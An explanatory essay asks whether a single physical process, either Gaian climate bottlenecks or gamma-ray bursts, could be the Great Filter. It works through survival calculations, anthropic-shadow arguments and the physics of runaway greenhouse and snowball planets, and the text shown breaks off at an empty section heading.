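# Could one physical process be the Great Filter? Gaian bottlenecks and gamma-ray bursts

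## The silent sky and the idea of a Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all the lifeless matter in the universe from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space and becomes visible from far away. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea to explain why astronomers see an enormous number of stars, many of them with planets, but no sign that anyone has settled or rebuilt any of them.

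Most candidates for the Great Filter come from biology, or from guesses about how technological societies behave. A physical process could also be the filter if it ruined almost every habitable planet. In 2016, Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver proposed the Gaian bottleneck, in which life dies out early on most planets where it begins because the climate runs away before life has come to stabilise it. Gamma-ray bursts, short and extremely powerful flashes that mostly come from collapsing massive stars, can harm life on planets thousands of light years away. Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez calculated in 2014 how often these bursts have probably done so.

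Earth is about 4.5 billion (thousand million) years old. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, and a kiloparsec (kpc) is about 3,260 light years. Our galaxy, the Milky Way, is roughly 100,000 light years (30 kpc) across, and the Sun is about 8 kpc from its centre.

### Fermi's question

The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. Jones reconstructed the story in *Where Is Everybody?* from letters by the three other people at the table, and dated it with the help of a *New Yorker* cartoon about flying saucers and missing rubbish bins. During a conversation about something else, Fermi asked where everybody was. The others understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials, and laughed. One of them, Herbert York, remembered that Fermi then estimated the chances of earthlike planets,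 life and technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York also recalled, less clearly, that Fermi attributed their absence to the difficulty of interstellar flight or the short life of civilisations.

Fermi never published on the subject. In 1975, Michael Hart drew the stronger conclusion that nobody has come because nobody else exists. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, therefore objects to the name "Fermi paradox", which is still in common use.

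The question has force because a civilisation should be able to settle the galaxy in far less time than the roughly 10 billion years the galaxy has existed. In *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, Annis estimates the settlement time by assuming that stars are about a light year apart. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would cross that distance in ten years, but Annis allows a thousand so that each new colony can establish itself before sending out its own ships. At that pace, the frontier crosses 100,000 light years in about 100 million years. He notes that more detailed studies give anything from 50 million to 1 billion years, and even the longest of these is a tenth of the galaxy's age.

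William Newman and Carl Sagan argued in 1981 that settlement could be slower still, because a long-lived civilisation must have slow population growth, which might stretch the process to the age of the galaxy. Their model treated the stars as stationary. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) included the stars' motion and found that their drift past one another carries settlements across the galaxy in at most about 300 million years, no matter how slow the ships are or how short their range is.

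In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) cites calculations by Lineweaver in which the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way is 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. If life elsewhere developed at roughly the same pace as on Earth, a great many civilisations would have had a head start several times longer than they needed to settle the galaxy.

### Hanson's chain of steps

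Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned the question round. Instead of asking where everybody is, he wrote down what has to happen before anybody can be anywhere:

1. the right star system, with organic molecules
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells, like bacteria
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
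8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonisation

He did not mean the list to be complete. Its first entry alone covers several requirements, the best known being that a planet orbit in its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a rocky planet can have liquid water on its surface. Water boils away if the planet is too close to the star and freezes if it is too far out. The fainter the star, the closer the zone is to it. A planet in the zone may still lack liquid water, because its surface temperature also depends on its atmosphere, which can change.

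Hanson argues that at least one step in this chain is far less probable than it seems. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could happen without extraordinary luck, and it is easy to imagine humanity's descendants taking the last one. If all these accounts were right, the universe would look crowded. But no alien civilisation has colonised Earth, dismantled Jupiter or visibly re-engineered the nearby stars, and astronomers explain what they see in other galaxies without invoking life.

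"At least one" could mean several. Hanson counts about nine difficult biological steps, plus two one-time tests: having the right star and planet, and avoiding self-destruction at the end. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) calculate in *The Great Filter* that if each of the eleven has a chance of one in a hundred, a star system's chance of passing them all is 10⁻²². The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. Anyone who proposes one process as the whole explanation is assuming that the filter is not spread across many steps like this.

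Earth's history is a poor guide to which steps were hard. Life appeared here more than 3.8 billion years ago, soon after conditions allowed, but this is only weak evidence that life starts easily. Hanson explains why with an example. Suppose somebody has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone who tries will fail. Among the few who succeed, the third lock takes 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. The times are similar because anyone slower ran out of time. Human beings, likewise, can look back only on a history in which every step was completed in time.

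### Three kinds of obstacle

The sky may be silent because life hardly ever begins. Or life may begin often, but nature kills it or holds it back before it produces intelligence. Or civilisations may be common but destroy themselves. The Gaian bottleneck and gamma-ray bursts are both explanations of the second kind, because they act on life that has begun but has not yet developed technology.

Hanson's list does not include natural destruction as a separate step, because it acts through the other steps. Evolution from single cells to brains takes a long time. A disaster that kills everything ends the process, and a lesser one sets evolution back and uses up time that the planet may not have.

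Explanations based on self-destruction require almost every civilisation to ruin itself separately, for its own reasons. Physical explanations might avoid this weakness. Ćirković therefore prefers explanations that need few independent causes, such as a gamma-ray burst that stops evolution over a large part of the galaxy at once. Physics also works the same way everywhere, so nobody has to guess at the motives of aliens. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) is still sceptical of natural disasters, at least random ones such as asteroid strikes, because some planets would escape by luck, and one can calculate how few could do so before the explanation fails.

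### Why life on Mars would be bad news

The filter's implications for humanity depend on where in the chain it sits. If the improbable step is behind us, in the origin of life or the long evolution of intelligence, then we have been extraordinarily lucky, and the silent sky is no evidence that we will fail. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation that reached our present stage went on to fail, and we have no good reason to expect to do better.

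Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, therefore hopes that Mars is sterile, a conclusion most people find perverse. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could then not be the filter, which would have to come later, perhaps in humanity's future. Fossils of complex creatures would be worse news than fossils of microbes, because they would rule out more of the past steps. Hanson (2021) states the general conclusion in his title, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*.

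The argument holds only if life on Mars arose independently. Life could have travelled between Earth and Mars, and Hanson points out that a discovery on Mars would then reveal very little about how easily life begins. The Perseverance rover has found organic carbon on a Martian rock. The carbon could have come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) reports that only samples brought back to Earth can settle which. *Mars Sample Return* (Anderson, 2026) reports that NASA has begun a new effort to fetch the rover's samples, but an answer may take some time.

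How bad the news of past life on Mars would be also depends on whether nature often kills young biospheres. If the samples contained microbes that arose separately on Mars and died out when the planet was young, that would be strong evidence against the idea that life rarely starts. But it is also what we would expect if most young biospheres die early, and Earth passed that sort of filter billions of years ago. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that, after a discovery of very simple life, we could still hope that the filter lay in the past.

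### Is an empty galaxy surprising?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) reject the assumption behind the argument so far, that the silence calls for an explanation. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. They generally put in one best guess for each factor, which treats every value as certain. Sandberg and his co-authors think this false certainty creates the paradox.

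They show the effect with a toy example in which the chance of a civilisation at any given star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each factor, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, several sometimes come out small together, making the product tiny, and about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average number of civilisations is still 100 because crowded galaxies offset the empty ones.

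The real uncertainties are far wider. Sandberg and colleagues argue that present knowledge leaves the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Using ranges instead of single guesses in the Drake equation, they get an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that humanity is alone in it. Using other researchers' published estimates for each factor instead gives a 30% chance. Neither figure takes the silence of the sky into account. Doing so raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. A fruitless search of a thousand stars barely changes it, while the top figure assumes that no civilisation has settled this part of the galaxy.

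*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, surveying combinations of eight parameters. No contact is the expected outcome for a great many of these combinations, including many in which life takes more than a billion years to emerge and become intelligent.

Other critics question whether the sky is really silent. Radio searches have covered so little of the possible ground that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat a comparison to searching a small pool's worth of seawater and concluding that the ocean has no dolphins. Wilman and colleagues reply that Hanson's last step is an explosion of settlement, which would be noticeable without a radio telescope. This reply seems right about radio searches, but it is less convincing against the other result in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. If settlements die out after a time, a galaxy can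 be partly inhabited permanently while large regions, perhaps including Earth's, stay empty for long periods.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's argument is the more damaging one for the Great Filter, and it depends heavily on one input, the uncertainty about how life begins. Because that factor is so much less certain than the others, they attribute the silence mostly to it. They conclude that the improbable step probably lies in the past and that the empty sky is very weak evidence of coming extinction. They acknowledge that this conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. Finding an independent origin of life on Mars would go a long way towards shrinking it, so Bostrom's worry could still apply if we found one.

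Even if they are right, they have described what we know without measuring anything about the galaxy. If the Milky Way is empty, something made it so, and the cause could still be failed planetary climates or gamma-ray bursts. But anyone arguing for either cause would need evidence from planets and stars, because the silence alone would no longer be a reason to think that something must explain it.

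## How lethal one process would have to be

A physical process is a sufficient single filter if it can explain an empty galaxy by itself, leaving about one civilisation or none. It would have to prevent civilisations on almost every planet that could otherwise have produced one. How lethal it must be depends mostly on the number of planets and on whether it affects them separately or together.

### Counting the survivors

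Let N be the number of planets in the galaxy where life would eventually develop technology if the process never stopped it, and let p be the probability that the process stops it on any one of them. The expected number of survivors is N(1 − p). Bostrom puts the number of stars in the galaxy at about 100 billion. If one star in ten has a suitable planet, and life begins on every suitable planet and always becomes intelligent, N is 10 billion. Those assumptions about life are surely too generous, but they are needed if one process is to be the whole filter, because a difficult origin of life would be part of the filter too.

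If N is 10 billion, a process that killed 90% of biospheres would leave a billion. One that killed 99% would leave 100 million, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave 10,000. The expected number of survivors drops below one only when p exceeds 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, or 99.99999999%.

A danger that each planet faces once, early in its life, such as the Gaian bottleneck, needs no further calculation. Gamma-ray bursts and asteroid strikes can come at any time and more than once, so a planet's chance of escape depends on how often they come. Suppose lethal events strike at random at an average rate λ, and life needs a time T to get from its origin to technology. If T is divided into short slices of length Δt, the chance of surviving one slice is 1 − λΔt, and the chance of surviving them all is (1 − λΔt)^(T/Δt). As the slices shrink, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. Of N planets, the expected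 number of survivors is N × e^(−λT), which falls below one when λT exceeds the natural logarithm of N, or about 23 for 10 billion planets.

The quantity λT is the average number of lethal events in the time life needs to produce technology. On Earth, that took about 4 billion years. If that is typical, and each event sterilises the planet, killing every organism including the microbes, then 23 events means one about every 174 million years.

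That requirement is less extreme than a 99.99999999% death rate sounds, because survival falls exponentially with the number of events. Every 2.3 extra events cut the number of survivors by a factor of ten. Even emptying the observable universe, with perhaps 10²¹ suitable planets, would take only about 48 events in the same period.

### When evolution gets another try

Most disasters kill less thoroughly. A setback is a mass extinction that removes complex life but leaves survivors from which it can evolve again. Bostrom points out that on a planet billions of years older than Earth, a species could see its civilisation collapse a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Life takes longer to recover from a setback than a civilisation takes to recover from a collapse, but the same reasoning applies. Setbacks can act as a filter only if they come so often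 that hardly any planet has a quiet interval, a stretch without a lethal event that is long enough for intelligence to evolve.

Let T now be the time evolution needs to get from the survivors of a setback to technology, and let L be the time for which the planet stays habitable. A quiet interval can begin when the planet first becomes habitable, and the chance that it lasts at least T is e^(−λT). It can also begin just after any event that leaves at least T of the planet's lifetime to run. On average there are λ(L − T) such events, and after each one the chance of T undisturbed years is again e^(−λT). The expected number of quiet intervals per planet is therefore

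e^(−λT) × [1 + λ(L − T)].

A very long lull counts once, however many times T would fit into it.

Based on Earth, rough values are 0.5 billion years for T and 5 billion years for L. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a post on Hanson's blog, dates the first visible traces of multicellular life in the fossil record to half a billion years ago and puts Earth's remaining habitable time at 1.5 billion years. On those figures, if a disaster killed every animal tomorrow, evolution could repeat the last half billion years and still have a billion left.

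Now suppose a planet has a 50% chance of suffering a setback in any period of length T. The formula then gives about 3.6 quiet intervals per planet. If we divide the planet's lifetime into ten blocks of half a billion years, the chance that every block contains a setback is (1/2)^10, or less than one in a thousand. Nearly every planet therefore gets at least one quiet interval.

To empty a galaxy of 10 billion planets, the expected number per planet must fall from 3.6 to 10⁻¹⁰. That requires a λT of about 28.6, or one setback roughly every 17 million years. If each event sterilised the planet, about a tenth of that frequency would be enough.

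The habitable lifetime hardly affects this result. Shortening L to 2 billion years, to allow for a long period of only microbial life like Earth's, changes the required spacing only to 18 million years. The recovery time matters much more. If evolution needed a billion undisturbed years, a setback every 36 million years would be enough, but if it needed only 100 million, setbacks would have to come every 3.3 million years.

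The formula also allows for life starting again after a sterilisation. A T of 4 billion years leaves little time for a second attempt, so the required number of events rises only from 23 to 25.

### The safest planets

So far every planet has had the same risk. Suppose instead that 90% of the 10 billion planets have a λT of 50, the other 10% have a λT of 2, and each event sterilises its planet. No biosphere survives on the dangerous planets. On the billion safer ones, the chance of survival is e⁻², or 13.5%, so about 135 million biospheres survive.

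The average λT in this galaxy is 45, nearly twice what the standard requires. If every planet faced that average risk, the expected number of survivors would be far below one. But the average is almost useless for judging a filter, because the outcome depends on the safest places. With a λT of 2, the safe group would have to shrink to about seven planets before its expected number of survivors fell to one. Any candidate filter therefore has to be lethal even in the safest parts of the galaxy. This matters for gamma-ray bursts because a planet's exposure to them depends on its location.

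Variation in risk between planets has a different effect from uncertainty about a risk they all share. Suppose every planet has the same λT, and an astronomer gives a 90% chance that it is 50 and a 10% chance that it is 2. If it is 2, about 1.35 billion biospheres survive, so the expected number is again 135 million. But now there is a 90% chance that the galaxy is empty. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found the same pattern in their toy galaxies, where the average was high even though many galaxies were empty. An argument that some planets must have been safe therefore needs evidence that risk really differs between planets, not just uncertainty about the size of a shared risk.

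### The argument from luck

Set out in full, Bostrom's argument that asteroid strikes and other random disasters would leave some lucky survivors has four premises:

1. A very large number of planets face the danger.
2. It strikes them separately and at random.
3. Each planet's chance of escape, though it may be small, is well above one divided by the number of planets.
4. One survivor is enough to fill the galaxy.

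Some civilization would therefore escape the danger and spread, and astronomers should see signs of it. They have seen none, so the danger cannot be the whole filter.

Bostrom spends the most effort on the fourth premise. He argues that life on Earth spreads wherever it can, that most resources are in space, and that a civilisation that stays at home for fifty thousand years may later decide to leave. Even if nearly all civilisations stayed at home for good, the exception would still settle the galaxy. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, makes the same case against self-destruction through global warming or nuclear war as the Filter. Global warming might destroy 100 million of every billion civilisations, or even 900 million, but Alexander cannot believe that it destroys 999,999,999.

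The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about quantities. A random process leaves no survivors if it strikes often enough, and 23 sterilisations in 4 billion years would be often enough. So randomness alone does not disqualify a candidate, and Bostrom's conclusion about asteroids also needs evidence of how often large ones hit planets. Earth's record supports his conclusion. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs came about 65 million years ago, many complex animals survived it, and nothing comparable has happened since. The setback calculation requires a worse event every 17 million years. It is unclear, though, how far Earth's record can be trusted on this question.

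The second premise allows for dangers that arise systematically. Bostrom thinks a dangerous technology is the most likely kind of future filter because practically every advanced civilisation might discover it and practically every one that did might be ruined. A physical process could work in the same way if planets normally developed in a way that led to it. Luck would then matter little, and the argument would depend on how many planets are exceptions.

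Ćirković prefers explanations with few independent causes, a principle he takes from a 1983 review by David Brin and calls "non-exclusivity". This preference also counts against disasters that strike planets separately. It is sensible when explanations are otherwise equally good, but it does not show that separate causes cannot produce a uniform result. If the physics of young planets drove nearly all of them to the same end, ten billion separate deaths would not require a coincidence. Anyone making this argument would have to show that the physics is that uniform.

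### Rarer life and several filters

There are two reasons the process might not need to be so lethal. One is that the first premise may be wrong, because few planets may ever have life and so face the danger. If life begins on only one suitable planet in a million, N falls from 10 billion to 10,000, and a process that kills 99.99% of biospheres is enough.

| Planets with life (N) | Share the process must kill | Sterilising events needed in 4 billion years | Average spacing |
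|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 99.99999999% | 23.0 | 174 million years |
| 100 million | 99.999999% | 18.4 | 217 million years |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 13.8 | 290 million years |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 9.2 | 434 million years |
| 100 | 99% | 4.6 | 869 million years |

The reply is correct, but it gives up the original claim. In the case with 10,000 living planets, the difficulty of starting life has already removed 999,999 of every million candidates, and the physical process does only the rest of the filtering. The table also shows that, for a process that strikes repeatedly, making life a million times rarer reduces the number of events needed by a factor of only 2.5.

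The other reply is that several moderate filters can together stop as many planets as one extremely lethal filter. Five independent filters that each stop 99% of planets let through 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, of them. Any one of these filters alone would leave 100 million civilisations in the galaxy, but all five together would leave one. This is a small version of Hanson's chain, and it is easier to believe in than a single process that never fails.

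The multiplication is valid only if the filters are independent. If the same 1% of planets were safe from all five, 100 million would survive. Wilman and colleagues report a similar criticism of the Rare Earth hypothesis, Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's proposal that microbes may be widespread but that complex life needs an exacting combination of conditions. Its supporters multiply the probabilities of these conditions as if they were independent. One condition is a planet like Jupiter to sweep up comets, but Earth might not have formed without Jupiter, so the two cannot be treated as independent. For filters in series, the calculation should use the share each filter stops of the planets that passed all the earlier ones.

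### Disasters with a common cause

Correlated events change the problem more than either reply does. In a correlated event, a single cause strikes many planets, so their fates are not independent.

If each of the 10 billion planets independently faces a disaster with a 50% chance of happening, about 5 billion survive, and the probability that none does has some 3 billion zeros after the decimal point. If a single disaster with the same chance would kill them all together, the probability that none survives is 50%. The expected number of survivors is 5 billion in both cases, but independent disasters leave close to 5 billion practically every time, while a shared one leaves either all the planets or none. Premise 2 therefore fails for a shared disaster, and we can no longer be sure that some planet survives.

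The same holds for setbacks. If each one hits the whole galaxy, the quiet-interval formula applies once, to the galaxy, rather than separately to each of 10 billion planets. The expected number of quiet intervals then has to fall below one instead of below 10⁻¹⁰. With T at 0.5 billion years and L at 5 billion, that takes a λT of about 3.5, or one galaxy-wide setback about every 144 million years. Setbacks that hit each planet independently would have to come every 17 million years to meet the 10⁻¹⁰ threshold. Galaxy-wide setbacks every 75 million years would keep the chance of any quiet interval below 10%.

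Wilman and colleagues distinguish between natural hazards confined to one planet or star and hazards that could perform "a synchronized reset over a large portion of the galaxy". Gamma-ray bursts are their example of the second kind, and Annis based a model of the galaxy's history on this idea. If the resets became rarer as the galaxy aged, life on many planets could start developing without interruption at about the same time, and the galaxy could go from empty to inhabited fairly abruptly.

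A common cause can explain the filter only for the planets it affects. If a fixed 1% of the galaxy lay beyond the range of every event, 100 million planets would never be reset, and the argument from luck would still apply to them. The events must also be lethal throughout the region they hit. An explosion that kills complex life on nearby planets but only damages it on distant ones gives the distant ones a head start.

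### What Earth's survival can tell us

Earth has carried life for about 4 billion years, but this doesn't show that lethal events are rare. Observers exist only on planets where life survived, so they would all find an unbroken history whether half of all biospheres survive or one in 10 billion does. For this reason, Bostrom calls it a mistake to treat Earth as a random sample of all planets.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, measure the effect with a simple model. A disaster has a probability P of occurring in some past period, and if it occurs, humanity's line survives with probability Q. The probability that the disaster occurred and we are here anyway is PQ. The probability that it did not occur is 1 − P. Given that we are here, the chance of finding the disaster in our past is therefore

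PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 9%. Someone who estimated the danger directly from the record would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, because no observer can have an unsurvivable event in their past.

The "anthropic shadow" of the title is the range of events too severe and too recent for any observer to find in their own history. This includes some setbacks as well as sterilisations. Ćirković and colleagues point out that the impact 65 million years ago probably left Earth unfit to produce observers 2 million years later, though observers did appear much later. We could not have found evidence of a comparable disaster in the very recent past.

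Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used an earlier version of the model against a favourite argument for the Rare Earth hypothesis. Its supporters say that Earth's disasters were frequent enough to clear the way for new kinds of animal but not frequent enough to end animal evolution, and that such a balance must be exceptional. Ćirković replies that any observer would find this balance in their own past, whatever the normal rate of disasters on habitable planets. Earth's history therefore cannot show whether disasters are more or less frequent on other planets.

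Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that all this is a mistake. He agrees that, given our survival, the true rate of potentially lethal events is probably higher than the recorded one. But he argues that our survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel.

Thomas's main illustration is a man who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, while his dog watches and occasionally barks at heads. If the dog never barks, its silence adds no information about the coin once the man has counted the heads, so the observed frequency remains his best estimate. In the analogy, heads are eruptions and barking is extinction. Extinction, unlike barking, would remove the observer, but Thomas argues that this makes no difference. In the extreme case, where every eruption is fatal, surviving for a long time is like seeing a thousand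 tails in a row, and we should conclude that eruptions are very rare.

If this reasoning applies to the Great Filter, it counts heavily against any severe obstacle in Earth's past, because Earth got through them all. Suppose sterilisations come just often enough to empty a galaxy of 10 billion planets. Earth's chance of lasting this long was then about one in 10 billion, so its survival would count heavily against the hypothesis. A very improbable origin of life would face an equally strong objection.

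Whether it carries over depends on how Earth came to be the planet in question, as one of Thomas's own examples illustrates. A researcher finds that ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet have never had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet if he went looking for centenarians, but a lot if he chose ten people at random in their youth and all of them reached 100. Nobody chose Earth in its youth, and in a universe of 10²² stars, at least a few planets would probably have observers even if the filter were extremely severe. Only on such planets could anyone study the filter, so our situation seems closer to looking for centenarians. Thomas, who holds that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, would disagree, and the disagreement rests on an unsettled question about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Until that is settled, Earth's survival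 is a weak basis for any estimate of p.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to avoid the problem by using the date of Earth's formation instead of its survival. If random catastrophes destroyed regions of space at a steady rate, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached their region. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combine estimates of when habitable planets formed with the survival factor e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes, and rule out a τ shorter than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

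This limit does not apply to either candidate here, although it appears to rule out the τ of about 174 million years that a sterilising filter needs. The time t in the survival factor runs from the Big Bang, so it includes catastrophes that happened before the planet existed. That makes sense for the case the limit mainly addresses, a vacuum collapse that would spread at the speed of light and leave nowhere for later planets to form. But a gamma-ray burst or a runaway climate harms only planets that already exist, so a planet's late formation is no evidence about how often such events happen.

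Evidence about p is more reliable when it comes from places whose fate did not affect whether we exist to observe them. Tegmark and Bostrom note that astronomers have measured the frequency of gamma-ray bursts directly, without this bias. Ćirković gives the example of Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star about twice as old as the Sun. Observations of its dust suggest that it has about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the solar system, so any rocky planet there has probably had a much more violent history of impacts than Earth.

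## The argument for a Gaian bottleneck

Our existence also didn't depend on what happened to Venus and Mars. Both may have been habitable about four billion years ago, and neither has lakes or seas now. *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (Chopra and Lineweaver, 2016) treats their fate as normal and Earth's as the exception.

The bottleneck is named after the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's 1974 proposal that living things take part in feedbacks that keep Earth's surface fit for life. A feedback is a loop in which a change has effects that amplify it (positive feedback) or damp it (negative feedback). An abiotic feedback works without life. Chopra and Lineweaver call it Gaian regulation when feedbacks that involve life stabilise a planet's surface. They adopt a version of the hypothesis from the biologists Andrew Free and Nick Barton, in which stability is largely a by-product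 of traits that evolved for other reasons.

### Six premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Wet, rocky planets in habitable zones are common, and so are the ingredients and energy sources that life needs.
2. Life may therefore start on many of them.
3. The surface of a young planet is unstable, and positive feedbacks tend to push it out of the habitable range.
4. The abiotic negative feedbacks that could hold it back are weak or absent for the first billion years.
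5. Life therefore lasts only where it quickly comes to regulate greenhouse gases and the planet's reflectivity.
6. Life rarely manages this.

If all six are true, most biospheres die young. This early extinction is the Gaian bottleneck.

The first premise has the best support. The Sun is an ordinary star, and surveys keep finding rocky planets at suitable distances from other stars. In their 2025 restatement, *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias*, Lineweaver and Chopra estimate that our galaxy's habitable zones contain tens of billions of wet, rocky planets. The main elements in living things are among the most abundant in the universe, and meteorites deliver amino acids. Starlight and chemical imbalances inside warm planets supply energy.

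Life also needs a recipe, the sequence of chemical steps from ingredients to a living cell. If the recipe seldom works, life is rare because it seldom begins, which is called an emergence bottleneck. Chopra and Lineweaver doubt this. They cite the biochemist Christian de Duve, who argued that so many steps lead to life that it must be either almost commonplace or a miracle. They concede that nobody has made life in a laboratory, even with all the ingredients, and that an emergence bottleneck is still plausible. Common ingredients are weak evidence that the recipe often works, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's enormous range for the origin of life reflects how little we know about it. The argument's other premises do not depend on this second one, though if life seldom starts, the Gaian bottleneck has fewer biospheres to destroy.

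Premises 3 and 4 are about physics. For roughly the first half billion years, large impacts heat a planet in pulses, deliver water and blast some of it away. After that, the best-known stabiliser of temperature is the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air faster when the planet is warm. Weathering works mainly on dry land, and Chopra and Lineweaver rely on a model in which land made up only 2–3% of Earth's surface 2.5 billion years ago. Low clouds might also help by reflecting sunlight, but high clouds trap heat, and nobody is sure which effect would be larger.

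Without something to stabilise the climate, the habitable zone is very thin. In 1979 Michael Hart calculated a continuously habitable zone from 0.95 to 1.01 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's distance from the Sun. Later estimates that include weathering put the outer edge between 1.5 and 1.7 AU. Chopra and Lineweaver think Hart's estimate may be more accurate for young planets.

### How a planet overheats

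A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much heat to space as it absorbs from its star. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre (W/m²). Normally a warmer surface radiates more, which cools it again. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain how this balance fails on a planet with an ocean:

1. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas.
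2. Eventually the air is so full of vapour that heat escapes to space only from a layer high up. The temperature of that layer depends on the properties of water and no longer on the temperature of the ground.
3. The planet's heat output therefore stops rising, at around 300 W/m². If the planet absorbs more than that, the surplus goes on heating it.
4. The whole ocean evaporates. Warming stops only when the surface reaches about 1,100 °C and glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.
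5. Ultraviolet light splits the water molecules, and the hydrogen, which is very light, escapes. An ocean the size of Earth's would be gone in a few hundred million years.

The last step makes the damage permanent, because without hydrogen there is nothing to make new water from.

A planet can also lose its water without reaching the 300 W/m² limit. The upper atmosphere is normally dry because rising vapour freezes out at a cold layer called the cold trap. As the planet warms, this layer moves up into thinner air and lets through a larger proportion of water. By Goldblatt and Watson's figures, warming the surface from 17 °C to 57 °C makes the air above the trap 21 times as moist, and hydrogen escapes faster. Greenhouse gases alone can cause this state, called a moist greenhouse, although under today's Sun that would take over 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than twenty times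 the present level.

This physics casts doubt on premise 3. Chopra and Lineweaver attribute early runaways partly to the young planet's large stock of greenhouse gases and partly to impacts. But carbon dioxide does not increase the sunlight a planet absorbs, so Goldblatt and Watson think that adding it is unlikely to set off a full runaway. An impact can set one off, but the steam slowly condenses afterwards. Only stronger sunlight can cause a lasting runaway, and the young Sun was fainter. The Sun has brightened by about 30% since then, so the early Earth would have absorbed about 185 W/m² if it reflected the same share of light as now. A planet like Earth should run away within about 0.95 AU of today's Sun, but that threshold would have been at about 0.83 AU when the Sun was young. Venus, at 0.7 AU, was inside it, while Earth was well outside.

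Farther from the star, a planet would have to lose its water through a moist greenhouse, which would need even more carbon dioxide than it would today. The danger is greater around small red stars, which give off intense ultraviolet light for a long time before they settle down and could strip their planets of water early on. The thresholds are uncertain. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) reports that estimates of the sunlight needed for a runaway greenhouse fell from 1.41 times Earth's present supply in 1993 to 1.107 times in 2013, and that in later models clouds might prevent a full runaway. A planet could still dry out through a moist greenhouse.

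### How a planet freezes

Runaway cooling depends on ice reflecting more sunlight than ice-free surfaces do. In *Gen-EBM* (2026), Bhatnagar, Bolmont and colleagues model planets that reflect about 77% of sunlight where they are frozen and 28% where they are not, so frozen areas absorb less than a third as much sunlight as ice-free ones. If a planet cools, its ice spreads, it reflects more sunlight, and it cools further. As the ice moves towards the equator, each degree of latitude it covers also has a larger area and stronger sunlight. If nothing stops the spread, ice covers the whole planet, which climate scientists call a snowball.

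At Earth's distance from the Sun, the same model has three stable climates: a snowball, a temperate climate and the very hot state that follows a runaway greenhouse. A planet's past determines which one it is in. At 0.85 AU the temperate climate disappears, and the planet settles at either about −50 °C or nearly 680 °C. This fits Chopra and Lineweaver's picture, in which impacts can knock young planets from one state into another.

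Bhatnagar and colleagues' model fits less well with Chopra and Lineweaver's claim that a lifeless planet has no tendency to stay habitable. The temperate climate in the model is stable without life, because a slightly warmer planet radiates more heat and a slightly cooler one radiates less. Chopra and Lineweaver leave this negative feedback out of their list. But it cannot keep a planet temperate forever. The model keeps the atmosphere's composition fixed, whereas a real planet gains and loses greenhouse gases over hundreds of millions of years and could drift until the temperate state no longer exists.

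Estimates differ on how cold a planet must get before it freezes over. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) cites studies that put the threshold at a global average anywhere from 7 °C to −8 °C. Earth seems to have frozen over, or nearly so, more than once and then thawed with its microbes still alive. Freezing can be temporary because the planet keeps its water, whereas the loss of an ocean's hydrogen is permanent. The cold half of the bottleneck therefore requires planets to freeze and stay frozen long enough to kill all life.

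### Where life could come in

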